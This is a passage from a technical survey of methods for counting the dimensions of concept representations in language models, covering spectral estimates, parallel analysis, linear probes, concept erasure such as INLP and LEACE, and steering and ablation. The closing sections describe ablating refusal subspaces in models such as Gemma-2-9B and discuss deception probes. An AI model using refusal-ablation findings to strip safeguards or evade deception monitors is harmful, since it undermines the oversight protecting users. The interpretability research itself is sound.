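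On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues then subsampled four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans, and the corrected estimate changed least with the number of images or recording sites. They also tested it on a Llama 3 model with 4,096-dimensional activations, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive ratio was far too low, but its pattern across layers was roughly right. The true dimension of real data is unknown, so the brain and Llama tests show that the estimate is stable, and only the synthetic test shows that it is accurate.

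Even after the correction, the participation ratio doesn't count concept dimensions. If one concept direction has 100 times the variance of each of 4,095 noise directions, the exact participation ratio is about 1,250, because the noise directions together hold nearly all the variance. Chun and colleagues handle measurement noise by multiplying values from two recordings of the same inputs, so that independent noise averages out. A language model gives essentially the same activations each time it runs on the same text, so a second run adds no information. Two wordings of every pair might replace the two recordings, but this would treat all effects of wording as noise.

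### Cut-offs from random matrix theory

A direct rule is to count the eigenvalues above the Marčenko–Pastur edge, σ²(1 + √(d/n))², where σ² is the noise variance. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents this as a principled way to find the number of components, but one that is often too simple. Eigenvalues fluctuate in finite samples, and the noise variance is usually unknown and may differ between directions.

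Unequal variance is probably the biggest problem for contrast pairs. Their differences also vary with topic, length and phrasing, and the rule counts every such direction whose variance is far above average, even if it is unrelated to the concept. The rule also misses concept directions below the detection threshold, so its result can be higher or lower than the concept's dimension.

*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) derives a stricter cut-off, chosen to reconstruct the clean matrix with the smallest squared error. The 4/√3 in its title applies to square matrices. For 200 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the general formula puts the cut-off at an eigenvalue of about 46 instead of 30.5, which a direction reaches only if its true variance is about 25 times the noise variance. Weaker components may be real, but their estimated directions are so inaccurate that keeping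 them adds more error than it removes. The cut-off of 46 is therefore a better guide to which directions to use, while 30.5 is suitable for counting how many components exist.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis estimates the noise spectrum from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes Horn's original 1965 method, which simulates data with independent coordinates, each with the same variance as in the real data. The method keeps a component if its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the corresponding simulated eigenvalues. Later users replaced the average with the 95th percentile. The method did well in early comparisons with other rules, and in one comparison about 65% of its errors were overestimates.

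Most users now shuffle the real data instead of simulating new data. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, analyses this version, which permutes the entries of each column separately so that every coordinate keeps its values but loses its correlation with the others. After several shuffles, the researcher compares the first singular value of the real data with a chosen percentile of the first singular values of the shuffled data, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first real value that doesn't exceed its percentile. Dobriban proved that, in certain high-dimensional models, the method selects the components clearly above the noise and misses the smaller ones. It works best when there are many coordinates and each component involves more than a few of them. Contrast matrices usually have plenty of coordinates.

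Column shuffling is useful only for the centred spectrum, though, because it can't detect the mean difference. Shuffling a column leaves its average unchanged, so every shuffled matrix contains the same shared shift as the real one. In the four-vector example, the first column is 3, 3, 3, 3, so shuffling doesn't change it.

Column shuffling also overcounts components when some rows are noisier than others, as happens when a few pairs have unusually long difference vectors. Shuffling spreads their large entries over all the rows, which makes the noise more even and lowers its top singular values. Noise components in the original data can then exceed the shuffled singular values and be counted as signal. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one true component in uneven noise, where column shuffling finds eleven.

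Their alternative, signflip parallel analysis, leaves every entry in place and flips its sign with probability one half, independently of all the others. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping leaves their distribution unchanged. A real component depends on the pattern of signs across a whole row and column, so flipping mostly destroys it. After T rounds, the researcher counts the real singular values that exceed a chosen quantile q of the flipped ones. The probability of finding a component in pure noise is at most

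1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1)

where ⌊qT⌋ is qT rounded down. With 19 rounds, and a rule that the real value must beat all of them, the limit is 5%. Hong and Cape (2026), in *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension*, extend the method to networks, and recommend as many rounds as one can afford and a quantile between 0.95 and 1.

In one test, Hong and colleagues used data with 60 rows and 5,000 columns, similar in shape to a small contrast matrix. On pure noise, column shuffling and signflipping each found a false component in 1% of runs, while three other published methods found one in every run. When the noise was uneven, signflipping still worked but column shuffling did not.

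Unlike column shuffling, entrywise signflipping can detect the mean difference, but only if the shift is spread over many coordinates. Suppose all 200 pairs share a shift of length 3 and there is no noise, so the real top eigenvalue is 9. If the shift is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, flipping the entries reduces the top eigenvalue to about 0.07. If the whole shift lies on one coordinate, flipping turns a column of 3s into a column of 3s and −3s, and the top eigenvalue stays at 9, so the method misses the shift. The method's result therefore depends on the choice of coordinate axes, even though the real eigenvalues do not.

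Strong components can also hide weak ones, which statisticians call shadowing. What remains of a strong component after shuffling raises the threshold that the others must exceed. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated data with twelve factors, one of them six times as strong as the others. The strong factor pushed up the top singular values of the column-shuffled data, and errors with occasional extreme values had a similar effect. To counter this, Jha replaces each entry with its rank within its column before shuffling. In contrast pairs, shadowing probably comes from the mean difference, which is often much larger than any other component of an uncentred spectrum.

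The choice of rule can greatly change the number of components found in real data. Hong and colleagues applied ten rules to 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths. With column shuffling, they found 133 components when they compared each singular value with its own shuffled counterpart, but only one when they compared every singular value with the largest shuffled value. With signflipping, the same two comparisons gave four and two. Two criteria that penalise extra components still kept 1,080.

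### Why flipping whole difference vectors fails

Flipping the sign of a whole difference vector looks like a natural test for contrast pairs, because it amounts to swapping which member has the concept. If the labels mean nothing, the swap shouldn't matter. But the test cannot find components. Let each εᵢ be +1 or −1 at random, and replace Δᵢ with εᵢΔᵢ. The uncentred second-moment matrix becomes

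M′ = (1/n) Σ (εᵢΔᵢ)(εᵢΔᵢ)ᵀ = (1/n) Σ εᵢ² ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ = M

because εᵢ² is always one. Every flipped dataset has exactly the same eigenvalues as the real one, however strong the concept signal is.

Centring makes matters worse. The real and flipped covariance matrices are

C = M − μμᵀ and C′ = M − μ′μ′ᵀ

where μ′ = (1/n) Σ εᵢΔᵢ is the mean after flipping. Subtracting such a term can only lower the top eigenvalue or leave it alone, so neither matrix can have a top eigenvalue above that of M, written λ₁. In the flipped data the shared shift largely cancels. The average squared component of μ′ along the first direction of M is only λ₁/n, so the top eigenvalue of C′ is on average at least (1 − 1/n)λ₁. With 200 pairs that is 99.5% of the maximum possible. In the real data the shared shift does not cancel, and centring removes it.

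The real top eigenvalue therefore tends to fall below the null, and it falls further when the concept is more consistent. For the four vectors, the real centred top eigenvalue is 0.5. Six of the 16 possible sign patterns cancel the shift completely and give 9, so the null's 95th percentile is 9. The test therefore counts zero components when every pair shares the same shift. This matters for the evidence on deception because *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used a sign-flip null on difference vectors and found no significant components in any dataset.

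Whole-vector flips can test the mean difference μ if one compares its length instead of the spectrum. The squared length of μ is 9 for the four vectors, while the flipped means have an average squared length of 2.5. Four pairs are too few for a significant result, because two of the 16 flip patterns give the full 9. With 200 pairs, the same test can detect quite small shifts. A significant result shows that a shared direction exists, but not how many more there are.

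### Null data without the concept

Flipping the signs of individual entries and shuffling the entries within each column both destroy correlations between coordinates. But activations contain many correlations unrelated to any one concept, so components that exceed these nulls may reflect topic or sentence length. Hong and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made the noise entries dependent in blocks, which caused entrywise flipping to overestimate the number of components. Flipping each block as a unit solved this, but it required knowing the blocks, and nobody has a comparable list for the coordinates of a residual stream.

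A better null baseline for a concept would keep the ordinary variation and remove only the concept. One way is to build pairs that are matched as closely as the originals, but where neither member has the concept, such as two wordings of the same harmless request. The researcher then runs the same procedure on these pairs, keeping the layer, position, centring and number of pairs unchanged. If the original pairs share a topic and the null pairs don't, topic differences will inflate the null and hide real components. If the original pairs differ in length as well as in the concept, the null pairs should differ in length too.

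### Stability under resampling

Another check is to split the pairs at random into two halves, estimate a k-dimensional subspace from each, and use principal angles to measure how closely the two subspaces agree. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to k angles. If the columns of V and W are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of VᵀW. For example, two planes in three dimensions that meet at right angles share a line, so the cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0.

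A researcher can raise k until the smallest cosine drops. Two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 10/4096, or about 0.002, so even moderate agreement is unlikely to be chance. The comparison should use whole subspaces rather than individual components. In the four-vector example, the second and third uncentred eigenvalues are equal, so a small change in the data can rotate those two components by any angle within their plane. The estimated subspace is therefore stable at k = 1 and k = 3 but not at k = 2.

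Comparing split halves understates the reliability of the full-sample estimate. For example, with 200 pairs, 4,096 dimensions and a direction that has 50 times the noise variance, the estimate from each half has a cosine of about 0.73 with the true direction. The errors in the two halves are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two estimates is about the square of that, 0.54. The estimate from all 200 pairs has a cosine of 0.84 with the true direction.

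*From Stories to Features* measures the reliability of a concept direction by the cosine between independent estimates of it. For all 1,036 concepts in each of three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the direction. This is good evidence that the directions are distinct and repeatable, but the test assumes that each concept has one direction.

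Stability can't distinguish a concept from a nuisance variable present throughout the dataset. If the harmful prompts are consistently longer than the harmless ones, both halves will contain a stable length direction, and collecting more pairs of the same kind will make that direction more stable.

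## Counting dimensions with probes and concept erasure

Probe estimates rely on labels instead of a spectrum, which helps exclude variation unrelated to the concept. But for a concept with two values, some probe methods return one dimension however the model represents the concept, and another can return hundreds.

### What a linear probe shows

For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes a score from the activation h:

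s = w·h + b

The probe predicts that the concept is present if s is positive. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, converts s into a probability and fits the weights that make the correct labels most likely.

A binary linear probe's score depends on h only through w·h, the activation's position along the direction of the weight vector w. So the probe always reads a single dimension, even if w has 5,000 entries.

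High accuracy on new examples therefore shows that one dimension is enough to read the concept on data of that kind, but not how many dimensions carry the concept. If the model stored ten copies along ten directions, training the probe would combine them into one w or use whichever copy was easiest to read. High accuracy on the training examples shows even less, because a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, when activations have more dimensions than there are examples.

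### Probes on the top principal components

Some researchers estimate a concept's dimensionality by training a probe on only the top k principal components of the activations and raising k until accuracy levels off. This estimate is misleading because the k at which accuracy levels off depends mostly on where the useful direction ranks by variance.

Suppose a topic t is either +2 or −2, a concept c is either +1 (present) or −1 (absent), and the activation is (t + c, c). With all combinations equally common, the activations are (3, 1) and (−1, 1) when the concept is present, and (1, −1) and (−3, −1) when it is absent. The second coordinate equals c, so one dimension is enough to read the concept perfectly.

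The first principal component points mostly along the topic, in the direction (0.97, 0.23). On this component, the two activations with the concept score 3.15 and −0.74, and the two without it score 0.74 and −3.15. An activation with the concept outscores one without it in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. With both components, the probe can use the second coordinate, and the AUROC rises to 1.0. Someone who estimated the dimension from where the curve levels off would wrongly report two. If fifty unrelated sources of variation were larger than the concept, the curve might not level off until k = 51.

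A linear probe on k components still uses a single direction in the original space. Raising k only widens the set of directions from which that one can be chosen. Kumar rejected the single-direction hypothesis for deception partly because of a rising curve like this, although the unrestricted linear probe, which also uses one direction, had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

The curve can also underestimate the dimension. If accuracy levels off at k = 1, the largest component is enough to read the concept, but smaller components may hold further copies of it.

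### Rank-constrained probes

A better test learns which dimensions to keep. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained a projection onto d dimensions together with a probe, a small neural network that predicted labels from the projected activations. They took as their estimate the smallest d that brought accuracy within five percentage points of the best they could reach. For a binary concept and a linear probe, this procedure would always return one. Their estimates are informative because their tasks had many labels and their probe could use non-linear patterns.

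The experiments used activations from two older text models, BERT (768 dimensions) and ELMo (1,024 dimensions). Predicting a word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags required 4 to 10 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. Predicting which of 45 grammatical relations linked two words required 3 to 6, and predicting whether one word was the grammatical parent of another required 11 to 21.

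Four dimensions can separate 45 tags. Even a plane can hold any number of classes if they sit around a circle, because each class then lies farther out than all the others in some direction, so linear scores can tell them apart.

Low counts could also arise because the network is flexible enough to fit any labels using a few dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas checked this by assigning tags to words arbitrarily. These tags needed 26 to 256 dimensions, usually with lower accuracy, so the small counts for real tags reflect how the models organise grammar. The check was less convincing for grammatical parents, where the arbitrary version had only three labels and needed 7 to 23 dimensions.

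The low-dimensional subspaces did not line up with individual coordinates. A probe that could only select coordinates needed more than half of them to do as well as one that could mix them. So a concept can take up very few dimensions and still involve most of the coordinates in an activation.

The five-point tolerance is a choice, like a variance threshold, and a stricter one would give larger counts. More importantly, the method finds the smallest subspace from which a probe can read the concept. Other subspaces may work equally well, and checking for them requires removing the first and probing again.

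### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe, projects the probe's direction out of every activation, and repeats this on what remains until a new probe can do no better than guessing the most common class. Many researchers have taken the number of removed directions as the concept's dimension.

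Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings labelled by gender bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. They used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies.

These counts are far higher than the number of dimensions one has to remove. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the word-embedding experiments and found that INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to stop linear classifiers from detecting the concept, while projecting out the difference in means took only one.

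They explain the difference by how a classifier chooses its direction. A support vector machine, the probe INLP mostly used, chooses the direction with the widest gap between the two groups. The points nearest the gap determine that direction, and the rest have little or no influence. Removing the direction closes the gap, but most of one group may still lie to one side of the other, so the next probe can still partly separate them.

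The four activations from the topic example show this. The widest gap between those with the concept and those without it runs along (0, 1), so INLP removes the second coordinate. The first coordinate is then 3 or −1 with the concept and 1 or −3 without it, and a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.75. INLP removes that coordinate too and returns a count of two. Projecting out the difference in means, (2, 2), instead leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in both groups, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart, and the count is one.

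INLP counts two dimensions only because the first coordinate mixes topic and concept. If we subtract the second coordinate from the first, the activation becomes (t, c). This loses no information, because adding the second coordinate back recovers the original activation. But INLP now removes c, which leaves only the topic t, and stops at a count of one.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved a general version of this. They took two independent Gaussian variables, S and N, let the sign of S be the concept, and set the activation to (S + aN, N). The best linear predictor of S lies along (1, −a). What remains after removing it lies along (a, 1), where the activation has the value

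a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N

When a = 0, this contains no S, so the count is one. For any other a, it still contains S, so a further probe succeeds and the count is two. In every case, one dimension is enough to predict the concept, and a well-chosen edit needs to remove only one. In simulations with large samples, the count was one in all 20 runs without mixing and at least two in all 20 runs at each of five mixing strengths.

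Jin and colleagues also showed that the count stays the same if one changes the measure of angles and the probe's penalty on large weights to match the mixing. But the data don't determine which measure of angles is correct, so this consistency doesn't show that the count is the concept's true dimension.

Correlated features can raise the count further. Guerner and colleagues describe a model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Grammatical number can then be predicted from the choice of verb, so a procedure that keeps erasing until number is unpredictable must also erase the information about which verb comes next. They avoid this by measuring information as if the concept subspace and the rest of the activation varied independently.

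The later rounds of INLP may remove little that is specific to the concept. On a word-similarity benchmark, embedding similarities correlated with human judgements at 0.489 after INLP and at 0.373 after a single projection along the difference in means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues produced the same improvement by adding random projections to the single one.

A high INLP count is therefore only an upper limit on how many dimensions one must remove, but a count of one is more informative. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three recent models choose between "a" and "an". They trained a probe on token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer, to predict whether a word starts with a vowel sound. The training words were those whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and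 "banana", yet the probe also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

After the probe's direction was removed, neither a new linear probe nor a small neural network did better than chance in cross-validation. The neural network's result is stronger evidence, because removing a single well-chosen direction can always keep linear probes from beating chance on a binary concept. It suggests that this feature is confined to about one dimension of the embeddings.

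### LEACE and the m − 1 rule

*LEACE* replaces the repeated search with a formula that makes the class averages equal, which is the condition for no linear classifier to beat a constant guess. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class average, so its average output is the same for every class. With any convex loss, including the usual training losses, varying the output around that shared value can't lower the expected loss.

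Making a concept with m classes unreadable to linear classifiers requires removing the differences between the average activations of the m classes, which span at most m − 1 dimensions. This means removing one dimension for a binary concept and at most 17 for 18 part-of-speech tags. The number can be smaller. For example, the averages of classes arranged in a circle span only two dimensions. With noisy data, however, the estimated averages will normally span all m − 1.

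Many projections remove the differences, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. With W as the matrix that rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction (called whitening), and P as the projection onto the class differences after that rescaling, the edited activation is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − average h)

where W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE centres the activation, whitens it, finds the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

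For the four activations, this means reading the concept's value from the second coordinate and subtracting it from both coordinates, which leaves exactly the topic.

| Activation | Concept | After removing the probe's direction | After removing the difference in means | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | present | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | present | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
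| (1, −1) | absent | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| (−3, −1) | absent | (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |

The average squared change is 2 with LEACE, against 4 for the ordinary projection along the difference in means. LEACE achieves this by reading along one direction, (0, 1), and subtracting along another, (1, 1). It is an oblique projection because it doesn't move the activation at right angles to the subspace it projects onto.

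On BERT, LEACE removed part-of-speech information with 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses this information, since the damage from removing it was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. When hundreds of dimensions are deleted, it is hard to know how much of the damage comes from losing part-of-speech information.

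The m − 1 rule makes linear erasure a poor way to count dimensions. For any binary concept that a linear probe can read at all, the count is one. For a concept with many values, the limit depends on how many labels the researcher chose. For example, splitting the noun label into singular and plural raises the limit by one without changing the model.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A non-linear classifier can detect a concept even when the average activations with and without it are equal. Suppose a concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing, and a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. But a small neural network can detect the concept perfectly by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign, which requires both dimensions.

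Real embeddings also keep a lot of non-linear information. A small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance on gendered words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a similar accuracy, 81.6%, after projection along the difference in means.

Preventing non-linear probes from recovering a concept usually requires removing more dimensions than preventing linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested a projection whose rank the user can choose, and found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection removed more dimensions. This steady change gives no natural point at which to stop counting, and the count would also depend on how powerful the probe is. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, and gives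 theoretical guarantees under stated conditions. Its edits need not correspond to removing a specific number of dimensions.

Even a linear score can still partly rank examples after a successful linear erasure. If the positive examples score 1, 1 and −2 and the negative ones all score 0, both groups average zero, but a positive example scores higher than a negative one two times out of three. He and colleagues point out that AUROC can therefore differ from 0.5, because the erasure guarantee covers expected loss and not ranking.

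An erased concept can also remain readable within groups, as in the face pictures and chest X-rays. He and colleagues proved that erasing it both overall and within each group sometimes requires losing something else. Suppose that within each diagnosis, patients with and without a chest tube have the same average embedding. Because tubes are more common with one diagnosis than the other, the overall averages for patients with and without tubes combine the diagnoses in different proportions. Those overall averages can match only if the two diagnoses also have the same average embedding, which would make the diagnosis linearly unreadable.

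He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the class averages within each diagnosis rather than overall. With m classes and g groups, this can take up to g(m − 1) dimensions. A binary concept studied in five contexts could take five dimensions, so the count depends on how finely the researcher divides the data.

### Measuring what a subspace contains

A subspace can be good for reading a concept but bad for removing it, so Naowarat and colleagues measure the two separately. They also check what happens to a different concept. Each of their four measures is the accuracy or error rate of a linear probe.

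| Measure | What the probe predicts | Which part of the activation it sees | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | the concept | inside the subspace | as accurate as with the full activation |
| Leakage | the concept | what remains after removing the subspace | no more accurate than guessing the most common class |
| Purity | another concept | inside the subspace | as many errors as guessing |
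| Interference | another concept | what remains after removing the subspace | no more errors than with the full activation |

They compared five ways to estimate a subspace. Multinomial logistic regression uses the weight vectors of a probe with one score per class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. Centroid PCA takes the principal components of the class averages. The covariance method uses the directions in which activations vary together with the labels. The fifth method is LEACE. They used random subspaces as a baseline.

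They also split the data into three parts, one to determine the subspace, one to train the probes and one to test them. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data for the subspace and the probes, which guarantees that LEACE has no leakage. Using separate data tests whether the subspace generalises.

Naowarat and colleagues studied gender and 28 professions in BERT, using the same kind of biographies as Ravfogel and colleagues. They also studied 39 phones (speech sounds) and 40 speakers in HuBERT, a model of recorded speech. The table gives retention, then leakage, as percentages.

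| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phone | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
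| Random | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| Ideal | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |

For gender, logistic regression and LEACE found different directions that both retain the concept completely, but only removing LEACE's direction lowers a new probe's accuracy to near chance. So high retention doesn't single out one gender direction, and a finding about the angle between gender and another concept may hold for only one of them.

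The table also fits the fact that LEACE reads activations along one set of directions and subtracts along another. Its retention nearly matches LDA's in every column because both read activations along the same directions. Its leakage nearly matches that of centroid PCA and the covariance method because all three remove the differences between class averages.

When two concepts overlap, erasing one with low leakage also removes information about the other. Removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while removing the subspace found by logistic regression left the rate nearly unchanged at 0.8%. Phones and speakers overlapped much less, and removing LEACE's phone subspace raised the error rate for speakers only from 20.1% to 21.2%.

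On new data, LEACE's guarantee is only approximate, because class averages differ a little from one sample to another. Leakage was 68.5% for gender in a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, and 29.6% for phones, well above the 7.8% for guessing.

Speakers are a harder test because Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from one group of people and tested the probes on another. With a LEACE subspace estimated from 40 speakers, probes reached only 48.9% accuracy using the subspace alone and 54.4% after it was removed. When the researchers used the same speakers for the subspace and the probes, accuracy after removal fell to chance. The 40-speaker subspace captured what distinguished those 40 people, and much of that didn't carry over to other speakers.

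They then estimated subspaces from 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions, up to the full 768.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Phone errors inside the subspace | Phone errors after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

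Leakage falls steadily, with no break that would mark the dimension of speaker identity. By 700 dimensions, the subspace holds nearly all the information about speakers, but a probe can also predict phones from it almost as well as from the full activation.

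## Counting dimensions by steering and ablation

Estimates from interventions, unlike those from spectra and probes, exclude information that the model never uses. But an intervention can push the model into states that no real input produces, in which case a low count may result more from the method than from the concept.

### Three interventions

V is the matrix whose columns are k chosen directions, and P is the projection onto the subspace they span. If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, P = VVᵀ. For other independent directions, such as cluster averages, P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

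| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + Vα | whether the directions can induce the behaviour |
| Ablation | h − Ph | whether removing the subspace suppresses the behaviour |
| Swap | h_base + P(h_source − h_base) | whether the subspace carries the information that distinguishes two inputs |

In an addition, α is a list of k coefficients, one per direction. In a swap, the model runs on a base input, but the part of its activation inside the subspace comes from a run on a source input. Researchers also call a swap subspace patching or an interchange intervention.

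Steering by addition alone can't give a dimension count above one if the coefficients α are the same for every input. The k directions then combine into a single vector, Vα, and adding a multiple of one direction has the same effect. Raising k only enlarges the set of vectors that Vα can be chosen from, as it does for the weight vector of a linear probe on k principal components.

Ablation acts on all k dimensions, but it sets the activation's coordinate along each one to zero, which may be an unnatural value. Suppose a coordinate is about 60 when a model refuses and about 40 when it complies. Ablation sets it to 0, a value that never occurs in normal operation, and the model could then refuse, answer or produce nonsense. A swap would instead change the coordinate from 60 to 40.

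Swaps can also reveal directions that steer a behaviour but don't carry the information that normally determines it. In the invented model with two contexts, adding (2, 0) flips the output from −1 to +1 even in context B. But the first coordinate is always zero in context B, so swapping it between two inputs from that context changes nothing. Swapping the component along (1, 1) works in both contexts.

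### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues combine addition and ablation in their definition of steering dimensionality. They score each response rᵢ twice: M(rᵢ) is 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and Q(rᵢ) is 1 if it is coherent and 0 otherwise. For subspaces with k dimensions, the scores over n responses are:

S_add(k) = (1/n) Σ M(rᵢ)Q(rᵢ)

S_abl(k) = (1/n) Σ (1 − M(rᵢ))Q(rᵢ)

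Addition is tested on prompts that don't normally produce the behaviour, and ablation on prompts that do. The steering dimensionality is t if both scores meet two conditions:

- S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t
- S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k above t

These inequalities set no minimum score, so a method that fails equally at every k has a flat curve and meets both conditions with t = 1. Wang and colleagues also require the control to be reliable, but they give no threshold for reliability. The two scores can also give different results. For one kind of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, addition levelled off after three dimensions, while ablation never worked.

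The result also depends on how the researcher orders the directions. Wang and colleagues intend t to be the size of the smallest subspace that gives control, but they test only the subspaces that PCA, SVD or clustering return. If the one direction that matters is the fifth principal component, ablation won't work until k = 5, even though removing that direction alone would have been enough. A plateau at t therefore shows that t dimensions are enough, but a smaller subspace might be enough too.

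The resolution is also limited. Wang and colleagues tested k = 1, 2, 3 and 5, with 50 prompts per test and three responses per prompt. At a score of 80%, the standard error is between about 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on how similar the three responses to a prompt are. Scores could therefore appear to level off even if adding dimensions still raised them by several points.

### Confounds and controls

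A larger subspace can look better than it is because it has more coefficients to tune. If a researcher tries five strengths per direction, one direction gives 5 settings and five directions give 3,125. If every setting has a true score of 80% and the researcher measures each on 150 independent responses, the best of 5 will score about 84% on average and the best of 3,125 about 91%. Scoring the chosen setting on new prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, removes this advantage. A fair comparison also holds the total length of the added vector fixed, because five perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector 2.2 times as long as each of them.

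Ablating more dimensions can damage the model. When Wang and colleagues removed three or five dimensions from Qwen2.5-3B, its responses became less coherent and the ablation score fell. The lower score is weak evidence of how many dimensions carry the behaviour, because the score combines suppression with coherence. Reporting the two separately shows which one changed.

Several controls help to rule out other explanations for a successful intervention.

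| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | any edit to this many dimensions would work |
| Subspace from an unrelated concept | any subspace with a lot of variation would work |
| Complementary subspace | the rest of the activation carries the same information |
| Held-out prompts | the directions or coefficients fit only the prompts used to choose them |
| Other behaviours and general ability | the edit changes the model broadly |

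The random subspace is the weakest of these controls. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average 2/4096, or about 0.05%, of an activation's squared length. A plane of leading principal components can contain far more, so removing it may have a large effect whatever it represents.

### Removing one, two or three dimensions

Sharma and colleagues measured the intended effects and side effects of ablation. They used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate 100 requests in each of five categories that models often refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each category, they estimated a subspace from 60 of the requests, using the differences between instructions to refuse and to comply. They then projected out the subspace and tested the model on 20 other requests per category.

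They measured the decision margin, which is the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". The self-effect is how much the margin changes for the category whose subspace they removed, and the collateral effect is how much it changes for the other categories. They compared three ranks on Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output.

| Rank | Self-effect | Collateral effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
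| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

A change of 2.1 multiplies or divides the odds of "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" by about 8, and a change of 4.3 by about 74. Sharma and colleagues chose rank 2 for their other experiments because it had a much larger self-effect than rank 1 and smaller side effects than rank 3. The self-effect rises up to rank 2 and then levels off, which suggests that the steering dimensionality is two.

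But rank 1 was the most selective. The second dimension added 2.2 to the self-effect and 2.6 to the collateral effect, so it changed the other categories more than the intended one. This second dimension may belong to a general decision to refuse or comply that all five categories share. If so, two dimensions could be a reasonable count for the general decision, but not for any one category.

The effects in the table are also averages of absolute values. Removing a category's own subspace made refusal less likely for some categories and more likely for others, including copyright and sexual requests in Gemma-2-9B. The table therefore shows how strongly the subspaces affect the margin, but not how many dimensions one must remove to suppress refusal.

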